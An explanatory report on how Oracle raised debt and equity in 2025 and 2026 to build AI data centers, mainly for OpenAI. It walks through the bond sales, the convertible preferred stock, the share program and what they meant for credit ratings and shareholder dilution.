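# Oracle's $50 billion debt and equity raise for AI data centers (February 2026)

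## How Oracle came to need outside money

On 1 February 2026 Oracle, an American company known for its database software, announced it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion in calendar 2026, about half by selling bonds and half by selling shares. According to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026), the company said it needed the money to build computing capacity that its largest customers had already contracted for. Those customers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the largest is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Oracle's fiscal year ends on 31 May, so the announcement fell in the third quarter of fiscal 2026.

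### From databases to rented computing

Oracle was founded in 1977. After an early project for the CIA, it bet on SQL, a language for querying databases, and later added programs for planning, finance and customer relations (Cafetech in English, *Oracle's revenge*). Oracle needed little equipment to sell this software, because each new customer got a copy of an existing program and, for most of the company's history, ran it on their own machines.

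Renting out computing capacity, including AI chips, is a different business, which Oracle runs through Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI). Oracle spent years behind Amazon, Microsoft and Google in this market, according to the trade magazine Treasury & Risk (2025). Those three are hyperscalers, companies that run computing centers on the largest scale and rent out their capacity. In *Financial Analyst Meeting* (2025), Clay Magouyrk, who runs Oracle's infrastructure side and is one of its two chief executives, put OCI's revenue for fiscal 2025 at $10 billion.

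OCI had a chance to grow because AI developers wanted more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which they train and run their models, than their existing suppliers could provide. In early 2025 OpenAI and Oracle became partners in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers in the United States. By June Oracle had disclosed a cloud contract worth $30 billion a year without naming the customer, and SiliconANGLE (2025) guessed that the customer was OpenAI.

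AI infrastructure is less profitable per dollar of sales than OCI's ordinary corporate business, and it ties up far more money. Magouyrk put the gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) at 65% to 80% for ordinary corporate customers and 30% to 40% for AI infrastructure.

### Why the money goes out first

In an example Magouyrk gave investors, a customer rents about one gigawatt of AI computing for six years at $10 billion a year, or $60 billion in all. Oracle's costs are $39 billion, leaving $21 billion, a margin of 35%. Land, building and power make up about 35% of the costs, and computing equipment makes up the rest, according to CRN's *How Oracle Is Differentiating For The Agentic AI Era*.

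Oracle's costs in the example are steady once the rent starts, at $6.4 billion in each of the six years after an initial $570 million, because accounting spreads the price of a chip over the years it is used. Equipment accounts for roughly $25 billion of the $39 billion total. If Oracle buys all of it outright, it has to pay most of that money around the time the first year's $10 billion in rent begins to come in. After paying for the building and power, Oracle would need somewhat over three years of rent to recover the equipment money, before any interest. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since some of the $25 billion is probably running costs rather than purchases.

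Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. Most of Oracle's capex goes on equipment, because it rents its data centers from developers. It often signs a lease commitment, a binding promise to pay rent, before the developer has finished the building. Doug Kehring, Oracle's principal financial officer, said on the *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call* in December 2025 that the company pays nothing on these leases until it receives a completed site, and that it buys the equipment very late in the process. Magouyrk added that Oracle carries expenses without matching revenue for only a couple of months. Even so, Oracle still needs years of rent from customers to recover the price of the chips.

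In the meantime, the developer usually pays for the building with a project loan, which is made for one data center and repaid from the tenant's rent. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that about 20 banks were arranging a project loan of roughly $18 billion in late 2025 for a campus in New Mexico, with Oracle as the tenant. Oracle is not the borrower on such a loan, but the lenders depend on its rent.

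The strain on Oracle shows in its free cash flow, which is the cash its operations produce minus capex. In the three months to 30 November 2025, operations produced $2.1 billion and capex was $12 billion, so free cash flow was about minus $10 billion. A company's free cash flow can turn negative even when its existing business is healthy, if it raises capex to serve new customers. It must then cover the gap from savings or new funding.

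### Ways to fill the gap

A company in this position can borrow, and the usual measure of how much debt it can bear is leverage, its debt divided by its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA). A company with $80 billion of debt and $20 billion of EBITDA has leverage of 4. If it borrows another $20 billion for a data center that is not yet earning, its leverage rises to 5 and falls only when the rent arrives. Oracle started with high leverage. It had borrowed heavily in the 2010s for acquisitions and share buybacks, according to IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026).

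Rating agencies use leverage and other measures to grade a company's debt. A rating of BBB- or higher (Baa3 at Moody's) is investment grade; anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. Many funds are allowed to hold little or no junk, so a downgrade to junk can raise a company's borrowing costs considerably. In January 2026, S&P and Fitch rated Oracle BBB and Moody's rated it Baa2, each one step above the lowest investment-grade rating.

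Investors' own judgment of a borrower's risk is reflected in the spread, the extra yield its bonds pay over US Treasuries of similar maturity. Spreads are measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. When investors grow warier of a borrower, the price of its bonds falls and the spread widens. Investors can also buy a credit default swap (CDS), a contract that pays out if the borrower defaults. Its yearly price rises when the market sees a greater risk of default.

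The other main way to raise money is to sell new shares. The company never has to repay this money, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the business. An at-the-market program lets a company sell new shares gradually on the exchange at the going price. Mandatory convertible preferred stock pays a fixed dividend, much as a bond pays interest, and must turn into common shares on a set date.

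Customers and suppliers can also cover part of the upfront cost. When a customer prepays for computing capacity, Oracle can spend the cash on chips. Some customers bring their own chips, and some suppliers were willing to rent chips to Oracle instead of selling them. Kehring said in December that the last two arrangements would let Oracle borrow "substantially less than most people are modeling".

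### September 2025: the contracts and the bond sale

On 9 September 2025 Oracle (2025) reported that its remaining performance obligations (RPO), the value of signed customer contracts not yet recognised as revenue, had risen 359% in a year to $455 billion. Safra Catz, then chief executive, said the company had signed four multibillion-dollar contracts with three customers in the quarter. She forecast that OCI's revenue would rise from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $144 billion in fiscal 2030. The next day the shares touched a record $345.69 (Deccan Chronicle, *Oracle Soars on AI Cloud Growth, Ellison Closes In on Musk*, 2025). They closed 36% higher, their largest one-day gain since 1992, and Reuters (2025) put the company's market value at $922 billion.

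Most of the new backlog came from one customer, OpenAI. Jin (2025), in *Oracle, OpenAI Sign Massive $300 Billion Cloud Computing Deal*, cited people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power over roughly five years, which would require 4.5 gigawatts of electricity. The contract was due to begin in 2027, according to *OpenAI Signs $300B Cloud Deal With Oracle to Expand Stargate Data Centers* (Bowden, 2025). Its average of $60 billion a year exceeded Oracle's annual revenue at the time and far exceeded OpenAI's. The $300 billion figure comes from press reports. When they appeared, neither company had set out the terms in a securities filing.

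Oracle expected to recognise only about 10% of the $455 billion as revenue within twelve months, according to its quarterly filing, cited in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* (2025). But it had to buy the chips before the revenue came in. Its free cash flow had already turned negative in 2025, for the first time since 1992, and analysts did not expect it to be positive again until 2029.

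On 24 September Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds, $3 billion more than it had planned, in six parts that fall due after five to 40 years. Orders peaked at nearly $88 billion, which let the banks lower the spread on the 40-year bond from the about 165 basis points they had first proposed to 137. Robert Schiffman, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, attributed lenders' confidence to Oracle's backlog, saying "contracts are in place, the demand is there". TwentyFour Asset Management's *AI investment boom hits the bond market* took the sale as evidence that investors were willing to buy the further $50 billion or so of debt that the research firm CreditSights thought Oracle might add over three years.

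### The autumn of not knowing

Oracle had not said how much more it would borrow, or in what form. At its analyst meeting on 16 October, it raised its OCI revenue forecast for fiscal 2030 to $166 billion but gave no outlook for capex beyond the current year. The shares fell by as much as 8.2% the next day on doubts about supply and profitability (Fortune, 2025).

Later that month, news emerged that banks were preparing $38 billion of loans for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle would occupy. Morgan Stanley's analysts now expected Oracle's debt, on their own adjusted measure, to rise from around $100 billion to roughly $290 billion by fiscal 2028, and they advised clients to buy credit default swaps, which protect against default (Treasury & Risk, 2025). Many investors did, and by 19 November the price of five-year protection had tripled to $111,000 a year for every $10 million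 of debt. The swaps had become a convenient way to hedge, or bet against, the AI boom as a whole, and few buyers thought a default was near.

On 10 December, Oracle reported quarterly capex of $12 billion, when analysts had expected $8.25 billion. It also raised its capex forecast for fiscal 2026 by $15 billion, to about $50 billion, compared with $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025. RPO had grown again, to $523 billion, with new commitments from Meta, Nvidia and others, but this time the larger backlog did not lift the shares. They fell 11% the next day, to $198.85 (Ford and King, 2025, *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*).

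Oracle had little cash to spare by late 2025. Its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, reported $19.2 billion in cash on 30 November, which already included most of the September bond money and $4.3 billion from selling a stake in the chip designer Ampere. In the first half of fiscal 2026, operations produced $10.2 billion and capex took $20.5 billion. To reach $50 billion of capex for the year, Oracle had to spend nearly $30 billion more by the end of May. If operations produced no more in the second half than in the first, the shortfall would be about $19 billion, roughly all the cash it held. Oracle also had $8.1 billion of borrowings due within twelve months.

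The same filing disclosed $248 billion of lease commitments for data centers and cloud capacity, a figure that neither the earnings release nor the call had mentioned. The leases had not yet begun, so they did not appear on the balance sheet. Bryant (2025), in *Oracle's $248 Billion Rent is Next AI 'Bombshell'*, observed that the total had grown by almost $150 billion in one quarter.

Brad Zelnick, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, had asked on the December call how much money Oracle needed to raise. Magouyrk replied that it depended on how many customers brought their own chips and how many suppliers agreed to rent theirs. He said he had seen analysts' estimates of more than $100 billion and expected Oracle to need "less, if not substantially less" than that. Kehring promised to keep the company's investment-grade rating, which IFR called a major shift for a company that had never had a formal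 debt policy. Neither executive said how much Oracle would raise or when.

By January, a group of investors who had bought the September bonds, led by the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan, had sued Oracle and the banks that sold them. They argued that Oracle had already been arranging more borrowing at the time of the sale and had not told them. They said they were "blindsided" when Oracle sought the $38 billion of loans seven weeks later, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Bloomberg calculated that paper losses on the $18 billion of bonds had passed $1.1 billion (Treasury & Risk, 2026). The loans were also in difficulty. The investment bank TD Cowen wrote in late January that US banks had pulled back from lending to Oracle-linked projects and that developers were struggling to find finance, according to Capacity.

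Credit analysts disagreed about why Oracle's bonds had fallen. Since September their spreads had widened by 60 to 80 basis points, and the company's shares had lost about half their value. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026) attributed the fall in the bonds to investors holding back because another huge sale might come at any time. Chalfin and Pugh (2026), writing for CreditSights on 26 January in *Oracle Client FAQs*, thought bond prices already more than accounted for the borrowing, which they put at about $70 billion through fiscal 2028. The bonds were priced like those rated two steps lower, in junk territory, and they thought this mainly reflected the risk that OpenAI might not pay. The first explanation fits the timing fairly well, since the bonds weakened in the autumn as reports of new borrowing came in. But the two explanations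 are hard to separate, because most of the borrowing was for OpenAI's data centers.

A clear financing plan could resolve only investors' uncertainty about how much debt Oracle would sell. At the end of January, some bond investors expected it to sell between $40 billion and $60 billion in 2026, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). A hedge fund manager told IFR that management had indicated that borrowing and Oracle's own cash flow would not cover all of the year's capital spending, but had not specified where the rest would come from.

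## The February plan and its split between debt and equity

On Sunday, 1 February 2026, Oracle announced that it expected to raise "$45 to $50 billion of gross cash proceeds", before bank fees, during the calendar year (Oracle, 2026). About half would come from a single bond sale. The rest would come from equity, through a small issue of mandatory convertible preferred stock and an at-the-market program to sell up to $20 billion of common shares. By Monday evening, Oracle had sold $25 billion of bonds and $5 billion of preferred stock. It had sold no common shares, and without them the raise would be mostly debt.

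### How firm the plan was

Oracle named six of the OCI customers it was building for: AMD and Nvidia, which design AI chips; Meta, the owner of Facebook; OpenAI; the video app TikTok; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Oracle's list is alphabetical and gives no amounts, so it doesn't show that OpenAI accounted for more than half of the backlog. Oracle said it was combining debt and equity to keep "a solid investment-grade balance sheet".

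Bond investors cared most about Oracle's statement that, after this one sale, it did "not expect" to sell any more bonds in calendar 2026. That wording is weaker than a promise, although IFR described it as a promise to stay out of the debt markets for the year. In its safe harbor statement, the warnings that American companies attach to forecasts to limit their legal liability, Oracle listed events that could change its plans. Customers might change the timing of their purchases or be unable to fund their commitments, and data centers might run late or work badly. New commercial opportunities might also lead Oracle to reconsider how much capital it needed, which is a wide exception for a company that had signed several giant contracts in the previous six months. Oracle accepted no duty to update the forecast except where the law requires it.

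Investors had some reason to rely on the statement, because breaking it would probably have made Oracle's next bond sale much more expensive, but it gave them no contractual right. It also covered only bonds, so Oracle could still borrow from banks, rent chips from suppliers and sign more leases, and developers could still take out project loans against its rent. The statement ran to 31 December 2026, seven months into fiscal 2027, so Oracle could sell bonds again to finance the last five months of that fiscal year.

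Over the same weekend, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Nvidia might back away from a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, an Oracle customer. Oracle responded on Monday that it was "highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments", according to Axios.

Oracle also kept more freedom over the use of the money than the press release suggests. Oracle's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the legal document that sets out the share program's terms for buyers, gives the intended use as "general corporate purposes". These may include capex, but also debt repayment, acquisitions, dividends and share buybacks. Such language is common, and Oracle's capex left little room for buybacks, but the wording does not tie the proceeds to any data center or customer.

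Oracle's $50 billion capex forecast was for fiscal 2026, and the company had already spent about two-fifths of it by the end of November 2025. It also funds part of its capex from its operations. IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026) therefore misread the size of the plan when it treated the package as paying for $50 billion of capex planned for the year.

Free cash flow is a better measure. IFR, citing the data company LSEG, reported expected free cash flow of minus $23.6 billion in fiscal 2026, minus $21.4 billion in fiscal 2027 and minus $17.9 billion in fiscal 2028, with capex rising from $50 billion to $62 billion and then $75 billion. Oracle had already covered about $10 billion of the fiscal 2026 shortfall by the end of November. That left roughly $35 billion to raise by May 2027, or $43 billion including the $8.1 billion of borrowings due within a year.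 On those forecasts, the plan would have funded Oracle until about the middle of 2027, before counting dividends on the common shares. The forecast shortfalls soon looked too low, as S&P expected a cash deficit of $42 billion by July 2026, according to PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit*.

### The notes

The $25 billion of bonds are senior unsecured notes. "Unsecured" means that Oracle pledged no particular asset, such as a building or chips, that holders could seize if it failed to pay. "Senior" means that the notes rank ahead of Oracle's shareholders and any debt it designates as subordinated. Freshfields (2026), the law firm that advised Oracle, described eight tranches, or separately priced parts, maturing from 2029 to 2066.

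Selling several maturities at once widens the pool of buyers, because insurers and pension funds often want very long bonds and other investors prefer short ones. It also spreads out Oracle's repayment dates. The longest notes, due in 2066, will far outlast the contracts that prompted the sale. OpenAI's commitment runs for roughly five years from 2027, so an investor who holds the 2066 notes to maturity is relying on whatever business Oracle has more than thirty years after that contract ends.

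Oracle's borrowing costs had risen since September, as the 40-year parts of the two sales show.

| | September 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sold | $18 billion | $25 billion |
| Number of tranches | 6 | 8 |
| Range of maturities | 5 to 40 years | 3 to 40 years |
| First proposed spread, 40-year part | about 165 basis points | about 225 basis points |
| Final spread, 40-year part | 137 basis points | 195 basis points |

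Orders for the February notes reached as much as $126 billion, according to The Star, which let the banks cut the 40-year spread by 30 basis points during the day. The cut saves Oracle $3 million a year on each $1 billion of those notes. The final spread was still 58 basis points wider than in September, which costs an extra $5.8 million a year on each $1 billion. IFR noted that Oracle had to offer a higher yield than its existing bonds paid to attract buyers.

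A noteholder receives interest and, at maturity, the face value, but nothing more even if OpenAI pays in full and Oracle's profits triple. If Oracle defaults, the noteholder has a claim alongside Oracle's other senior unsecured creditors. A noteholder who sells early can lose money even without a default, because bond prices fall when yields rise. At yields of 6% to 7%, a rise of one percentage point cuts the price of a 40-year bond by roughly an eighth and that of a three-year bond by less than 3%.

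Of the three parts of the plan, only the notes add to Oracle's debt, and so to its leverage. IFR put the company's total debt after the sale at almost $133 billion. If Oracle had raised the whole $50 billion in bonds, its debt would have been about $158 billion, and its leverage would have been 19% higher for the same earnings.

### The preferred stock, worked through

Each share of Oracle's preferred stock has a face value of $100,000, which is too large for many investors. A bank therefore holds the preferred shares and issues depositary shares that each represent 1/2,000 of one, or $50 at face value. Oracle sold 100 million depositary shares for $5 billion, and the sale closed on 5 February, according to a filing by Oracle (2026).

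The dividend is 6.5% a year, or $3.25 on each depositary share and $325 million on the whole issue. Oracle can pay it in cash or, within limits, in common shares. If Oracle skips a payment, the unpaid amount accumulates, and until Oracle has paid it, the company generally cannot pay a dividend on its common shares or buy them back. This penalty is milder than the one for missing interest on a bond, which can put a company in default.

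On a set date each depositary share turns into common shares, whether or not the holder wants it to. The number depends on how Oracle's share price then compares with a reference price, P, of $160.06. This was the closing price on Monday, 2 February, after a fall of 2.7% that day. The "conversion premium" of 25% sets a second price at 1.25P, or $200.08. If S is the share price at conversion, the holder of one depositary share receives:

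- 50/P common shares, or 0.3124, if S is at or below $160.06;
- 50/S common shares, which are worth exactly $50, if S is between $160.06 and $200.08;
- 50/(1.25P) common shares, or 0.2499, if S is at or above $200.08.

The table shows the result at various share prices, excluding dividends. The last column gives the value of $50 invested directly in common shares at $160.06.

| Oracle share price at conversion | Common shares received | Their value | $50 in common shares instead |
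|---|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 0.3124 | $31.24 | $31.24 |
| $130.00 | 0.3124 | $40.61 | $40.61 |
| $160.06 | 0.3124 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $180.00 | 0.2778 | $50.00 | $56.23 |
| $200.08 | 0.2499 | $50.00 | $62.50 |
| $250.00 | 0.2499 | $62.48 | $78.10 |
| $300.00 | 0.2499 | $74.97 | $93.71 |

Below $160.06, the holder bears the whole fall in the share price, as a common shareholder would. The holder gains nothing as the shares rise from $160.06 to $200.08. Above $200.08, the holder gains again, but with a fifth fewer shares than $50 would have bought at the start. The dividend compensates the holder for these terms.

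Mandatory convertibles usually run for about three years, which would bring $9.75 in dividends per depositary share. With that income, and ignoring tax and the time value of money, a buyer would break even if Oracle's shares ended at about $129, a fall of 19.5%. The buyer would do better than a common shareholder at any final price below about $191 and worse at any price above it. (Counting the dividend on the common shares would lower that crossover somewhat.)

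Selling $5 billion of common shares at $160.06 would have created 31.2 million new shares. The preferred stock will convert into at most that many, apart from any dividends Oracle pays in shares, and into only 25.0 million if the share price has risen by a quarter or more. On a base of 2.87 billion shares, the dilution is 0.9% to 1.1%. Oracle is paying $325 million a year for the chance to issue up to a fifth fewer shares and for getting all $5 billion within days.

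Oracle got fairly good terms. The banks had offered investors a dividend between 6.25% and 7.25%, with the size and the premium already fixed, and the final 6.5% was near the low end. The buyers included ordinary share investors, funds that seek dividend income, credit investors and convertible-arbitrage funds, which typically buy a convertible and bet against the common shares to hedge it. Bankers on the deal told IFR that Oracle could have sold more. It had not given the banks the customary option to enlarge the sale by 15%, which would have raised another $750 million.

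The depositary shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so holders can see gains or losses before conversion. The shares have reached $70.41 but were down to $33.40 in early December 2026, a third below the issue price, according to Upstox's *Oracle Share Price* (2026).

### The share program

Banks underwrote the notes and the preferred stock, agreeing to buy a stated amount at a stated price. For the common shares, five banks agreed only to act as Oracle's sales agents. Oracle tells them the maximum number of shares to sell and the lowest price to accept, and they sell the shares in ordinary trading on the exchange. They must make "reasonable efforts" to sell the shares, without guaranteeing that they will sell. Their commission is at most 0.5%, or $100 million on the full $20 billion, and Oracle receives the cash one business day after each sale. The agreement also allows sales of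 large blocks and forward sales, in which Oracle agrees to terms now but delivers the shares and collects the money later.

Oracle can sell up to $20 billion of shares, with no minimum, and either side can suspend the program by notifying the other. Oracle therefore described its total proceeds in the prospectus as "not determinable at this time". IFR expected Oracle to sell the shares "over the coming weeks", but the company had committed only to selling them "flexibly over time".

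If its share price falls, Oracle can still raise the same maximum amount, because the ceiling is in dollars, but it must issue more shares to reach it. The prospectus gives an example using the 30 January closing price of $164.58, at which Oracle would issue 121.5 million new shares on top of the 2,872.6 million outstanding at the end of November. The number of new shares would vary widely at other prices.

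| Average price of shares sold | New shares needed for $20 billion | Increase in share count |
|---|---|---|
| $345.69 (record high, September 2025) | 57.9 million | 2.0% |
| $164.58 (30 January 2026) | 121.5 million | 4.2% |
| $136.48 (6 February 2026) | 146.5 million | 5.1% |
| $100.00 (illustration) | 200.0 million | 7.0% |

The share price can still affect how much money Oracle raises, because it affects how much stock Oracle wants to sell. A board that thinks $136 a share undervalues the company has good reason to wait. But waiting delays cash that Oracle needs for chips, which it must pay for on a schedule largely set by its customers' contracts. This problem is greatest when investors doubt the AI contracts, because the share price is then likely to be low and lenders are likely to want more equity in place to absorb losses first.

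Slow selling can also hurt existing shareholders before it begins. Oracle warned in the prospectus that the mere perception that it might sell large amounts of stock could lower the share price. IFR credited the package with removing an "overhang", the uncertainty over funding that had depressed the shares. But the program created another overhang for shareholders, since Oracle could sell new stock on any trading day.

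Dilution alone does not make shareholders poorer. If Oracle sells 121.5 million shares at $164.58, an investor who owned 1% of the company would own about 0.96% of a company with $20 billion more cash, and would be no poorer if $164.58 was a fair price. The investor loses if the shares were worth more than that, or if Oracle spends the cash on data centers that earn too little. Oracle's shareholders were already used to some dilution from employee stock awards. Employees held rights to another 87.7 million shares that had not yet vested, equal to 3.1% of those outstanding.

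Common shareholders, new and old, take the first loss if the data centers perform poorly. In a liquidation, Oracle would have to repay all its debt and then the preferred stock before common shareholders received anything. The prospectus lists about $174.5 billion of debt ranking ahead of them on 30 November 2025. That figure is hard to reconcile with IFR's total of almost $133 billion after the February sale, which implies about $108 billion before it. The prospectus may use a broader definition of debt, or its figure may be a mistake. In return for taking the first loss, common shareholders alone keep any gain left after Oracle has paid its creditors and preferred holders.

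### Why half and half

Oracle says it split the raise to protect its investment-grade rating, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. The equity half pays for chips without adding debt, which holds leverage down until the rent comes in. Rating agencies viewed this favorably, and all three affirmed their ratings in February, though Moody's and S&P kept a negative outlook. PPC Land reported that S&P later cut its forecast of Oracle's adjusted leverage in fiscal 2027 from 4.8 to about 4.5. According to the same report, S&P attributed part of the improvement to the preferred stock and the planned share sales. The new forecast was still too high for S&P's BBB rating, which Oracle lost in July.

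Oracle was also constrained by how much of its debt bond investors would hold. Before the February sale, it already had about $95 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US investment-grade debt, more than any other company outside finance. Many funds limit how much of one company's debt they hold, however sound they think the company is. A portfolio manager told IFR that "there is so much Oracle paper around and everyone owns it", and took the equity as a sign that Oracle knew investment-grade lenders could not fund everything. Bond investors, some of whom had expected far more, were relieved when Oracle sold $25 billion and said no more would follow.

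Few had expected Oracle to raise equity so early. Lindsay Tyler and David Hamburger, credit analysts at Morgan Stanley, had thought it would wait until it was at greater risk of becoming a "fallen angel", a company whose rating drops from investment grade to junk. In a note quoted in Markets Media Europe's *Investor Demand* (2026), they wrote that Oracle now seemed to recognise that renting out AI chips required more equity funding. They were still cautious about the longer term because they saw the raise as one step in a buildout lasting several years.

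Moving early had a practical advantage because investors lend on better terms when they know that shareholders are putting in money that ranks below the debt. IFR reported that the preferred stock and the share program had helped Oracle get better terms on the notes. It is hard to say by how much because, on the same day, Oracle announced the equity, the size of the bond sale and its intention to sell no more bonds, and any of these could have attracted buyers.

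The main objection to the split is the low share price. Oracle's shares had lost more than half their value since September, when the company chose to borrow $18 billion and sell no stock. Raising $20 billion at the September record would have required fewer than half as many new shares as at the price on 30 January. Part of Oracle's older debt comes from the 2010s, when it borrowed to buy back the same stock it now planned to sell. But Oracle could not easily wait for the price to recover. Fitch pointed out that its contracts oblige it to provide the computing capacity, so postponing the spending would have risked breaking its commitments to customers.

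Raising all $50 billion by selling common shares at $164.58 would have increased the share count by 10.6%, compared with about 5.3% for the plan's equity half if the preferred stock converts at its maximum rate. Bonds leave shareholders with a larger part of the profits if the data centers do well, and interest, unlike dividends, is generally tax-deductible. Under an even split, lenders accept Oracle taking on more debt than they would like, and shareholders accept a smaller stake.

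Oracle controlled how evenly the raise would split between debt and equity, because it kept the preferred stock small and left four-fifths of the planned equity, or $20 billion, to a share program with no minimum. When the preferred sale closed on 5 February, five-sixths of the money raised was debt. Oracle needed at least $15 billion from the share program to reach the bottom of its $45 billion to $50 billion range, but Oracle (2026) said in March that it had not yet started selling. The share count in Oracle's *Form 10-K Annual Report* (2026) was only about 8 million higher on 12 June than at the end of November, so the company could have sold little, if anything, through the program by then. In July, S&P still counted the $20 billion as planned.

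## What Oracle actually raised in 2026

Between February and early November 2026, Oracle sold $70 billion of securities. By the end of August it had raised $50 billion under the February plan, the top of its $45 billion to $50 billion range. On 2 November it priced another $20 billion of shares and notes, which it had not mentioned in the February plan. Counting the preferred stock as equity, the $70 billion is exactly half debt and half equity, the same balance Oracle announced in February.

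The amounts below are before fees. They include the September 2025 notes because Oracle sold those notes in the same fiscal year as the February securities.

| Date | What Oracle sold | Amount | Fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Senior notes | $18 billion | 2026 |
| February 2026 | Senior notes | $25 billion | 2026 |
| February 2026 | Mandatory convertible preferred stock | $5 billion | 2026 |
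| June to August 2026 | Common shares, through the at-the-market program | $20 billion | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Common shares, in a single sale | $10 billion | 2027 |
| November 2026 | Senior notes | $10 billion | 2027 |

In its annual results, Oracle (2026) said it had raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026. This $48 billion total covers different sales from the $50 billion February plan. It includes $18 billion of notes that Oracle sold in September 2025, before it announced the plan, and excludes the share program, which Oracle had not used by the end of the fiscal year. Oracle's *Notes Payable and Other Borrowings* (2026), a note to its annual accounts, lists each bond with its issue date, and the bonds from fiscal 2026 add up to exactly $43 billion. Oracle raised only $30 billion of the fiscal-year total in calendar 2026.

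Oracle's borrowings rose by $37.2 billion over fiscal 2026, from $92.9 billion to $130.1 billion, so about $5.8 billion of the $43 billion in new debt in effect repaid earlier notes and loans.

The ledger leaves out bank credit. On 6 March Oracle replaced a $6 billion credit line with a $10 billion one that runs until March 2031. It had drawn nothing on the new line by the end of May.

### Selling the $20 billion of shares

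Oracle had sold nothing under the share program by 31 May, according to *Stockholders' Equity* (Oracle, 2026), a note to its annual accounts. It sold the full $20 billion in the quarter to 31 August, as it announced in September (Oracle, 2026). The cash flow statement published with those results shows proceeds of $19.909 billion after costs (Oracle, 2026). The sale therefore cost about $91 million, slightly less than the maximum commission of 0.5%.

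The September results don't include the number of shares sold or their average price, but the change in share count allows an estimate. The data service ROIC, on its page *Oracle Corporation*, lists 2,880 million shares outstanding at the end of May and 3,024 million at the end of August. If the program accounts for all 144 million new shares, Oracle sold them at an average of about $139. The average was probably somewhat higher, because employees also receive new shares when their stock awards vest. If employees received 10 million of the new shares, for example, the average was about $149. At February's example price of $164.58, Oracle would have had to sell only 121.5 million shares to raise the same amount.

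Oracle missed a much better price in the spring. ROIC's figures for its market value imply a share price of about $226 at the end of May and $149 at the end of August. Raising $20 billion at $226 would have required about 88 million shares, though Oracle probably could not have sold that many at that price, since heavy selling would have pushed it down. Companies also usually avoid selling shares just before publishing important news, and in early June Oracle had both its annual results and a new funding plan to announce. Still, it sold nothing during the rise, although it had said in February that it would time its sales according to market conditions and its need for capital.

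Oracle had $31.3 billion in cash at the end of May, so it was under little immediate pressure to sell shares. That changed in the quarter to August, when capital spending reached $28.5 billion, more than half of what Oracle had spent in all of fiscal 2026. Customers prepaid $11.4 billion, which limited the free cash flow deficit to $5.4 billion. Oracle also repaid $4.2 billion of debt and paid $1.6 billion in dividends. It finished August with $36.4 billion in cash, but would have had about $16 billion without the share program.

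### The June figure

On 10 June Oracle said it expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 June. This included the $20 billion share program announced in February, so only about $20 billion was new. RTTNews' *Oracle Q4 Results Strong, Outlook Positive, But Stock Drops* (2026) also described the plan as raising around $20 billion more. Oracle's shares fell 5% in after-hours trading that evening, Babu reported for Reuters, and were down about 10%, at $183.18, before trading opened the next day, according to RTTNews.

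Oracle also said in June that it did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026. Together, these statements implied that it would sell any debt in the new $20 billion between January and May 2027.

The extra money was probably for the year ahead, not to cover an unexpected shortfall in the year just ended. Oracle's capex in fiscal 2026 was $55.7 billion, above its forecast of $50 billion, but its operations generated a record $32 billion in cash, partly because customers had begun to prepay. Free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, almost exactly what analysts had forecast in February.

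### The October cap and the November sale

On 28 October, at an investor day in Las Vegas, Oracle said it would limit new fundraising to $20 billion through May 2030, the end of fiscal 2030. It planned to split this evenly between shares and debt. Dina (2026) reported in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* that Oracle's stock rose as much as 14% that day. The company had also forecast that its free cash flow would turn positive late in fiscal 2028, much earlier than analysts expected.

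The cap applies to money Oracle raises by selling shares and debt to investors. It excludes the $20 billion share program that Oracle had already completed and any borrowing to replace debt that falls due, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). In June Oracle had expected to raise $40 billion in fiscal 2027 alone, half of it through the share program, but it was now telling investors that the remaining $20 billion would have to last four fiscal years.

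Oracle used the whole allowance five days later, on Monday, 2 November. It priced 86,206,897 common shares at $116 each, for a total of $10 billion, and $10 billion of notes with fixed annual interest rates of 7.000% to 8.650%. It expected both sales to close on 4 November, and either could close without the other. As in February, Oracle said only that it intended to use the money for general corporate purposes.

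The sale price was 11.2% below the previous Friday's close of $130.67. At that close, Oracle could have raised $10 billion with 76.5 million shares, but the lower price meant issuing almost 10 million more. Part of the gap came from a fall in the market price once investors learned of the sale. The shares were down 3.5% before trading opened on Monday, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). Another at-the-market program would have let Oracle sell at the going price, but it would have taken weeks or months.

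The November shares increased the share count by 2.9%. Together with the summer's new shares, they raised it by 8%, from 2,880 million to about 3,110 million. The preferred stock will add at most another 31 million shares when it converts on 15 January 2029.

Commentators disagreed about what the sale meant for the cap. Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*, thought the sale cast doubt on the value of Oracle's promise and raised questions about how urgently the company needed cash. Hess (2026), in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds*, saw the fall in the shares as a sign that investors were growing wary of hyperscalers borrowing so far ahead of their AI revenue. On 3 November, however, the shares rose about 6%. Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Rallies 6%*, attributed the recovery to relief that Oracle had dealt with its funding.

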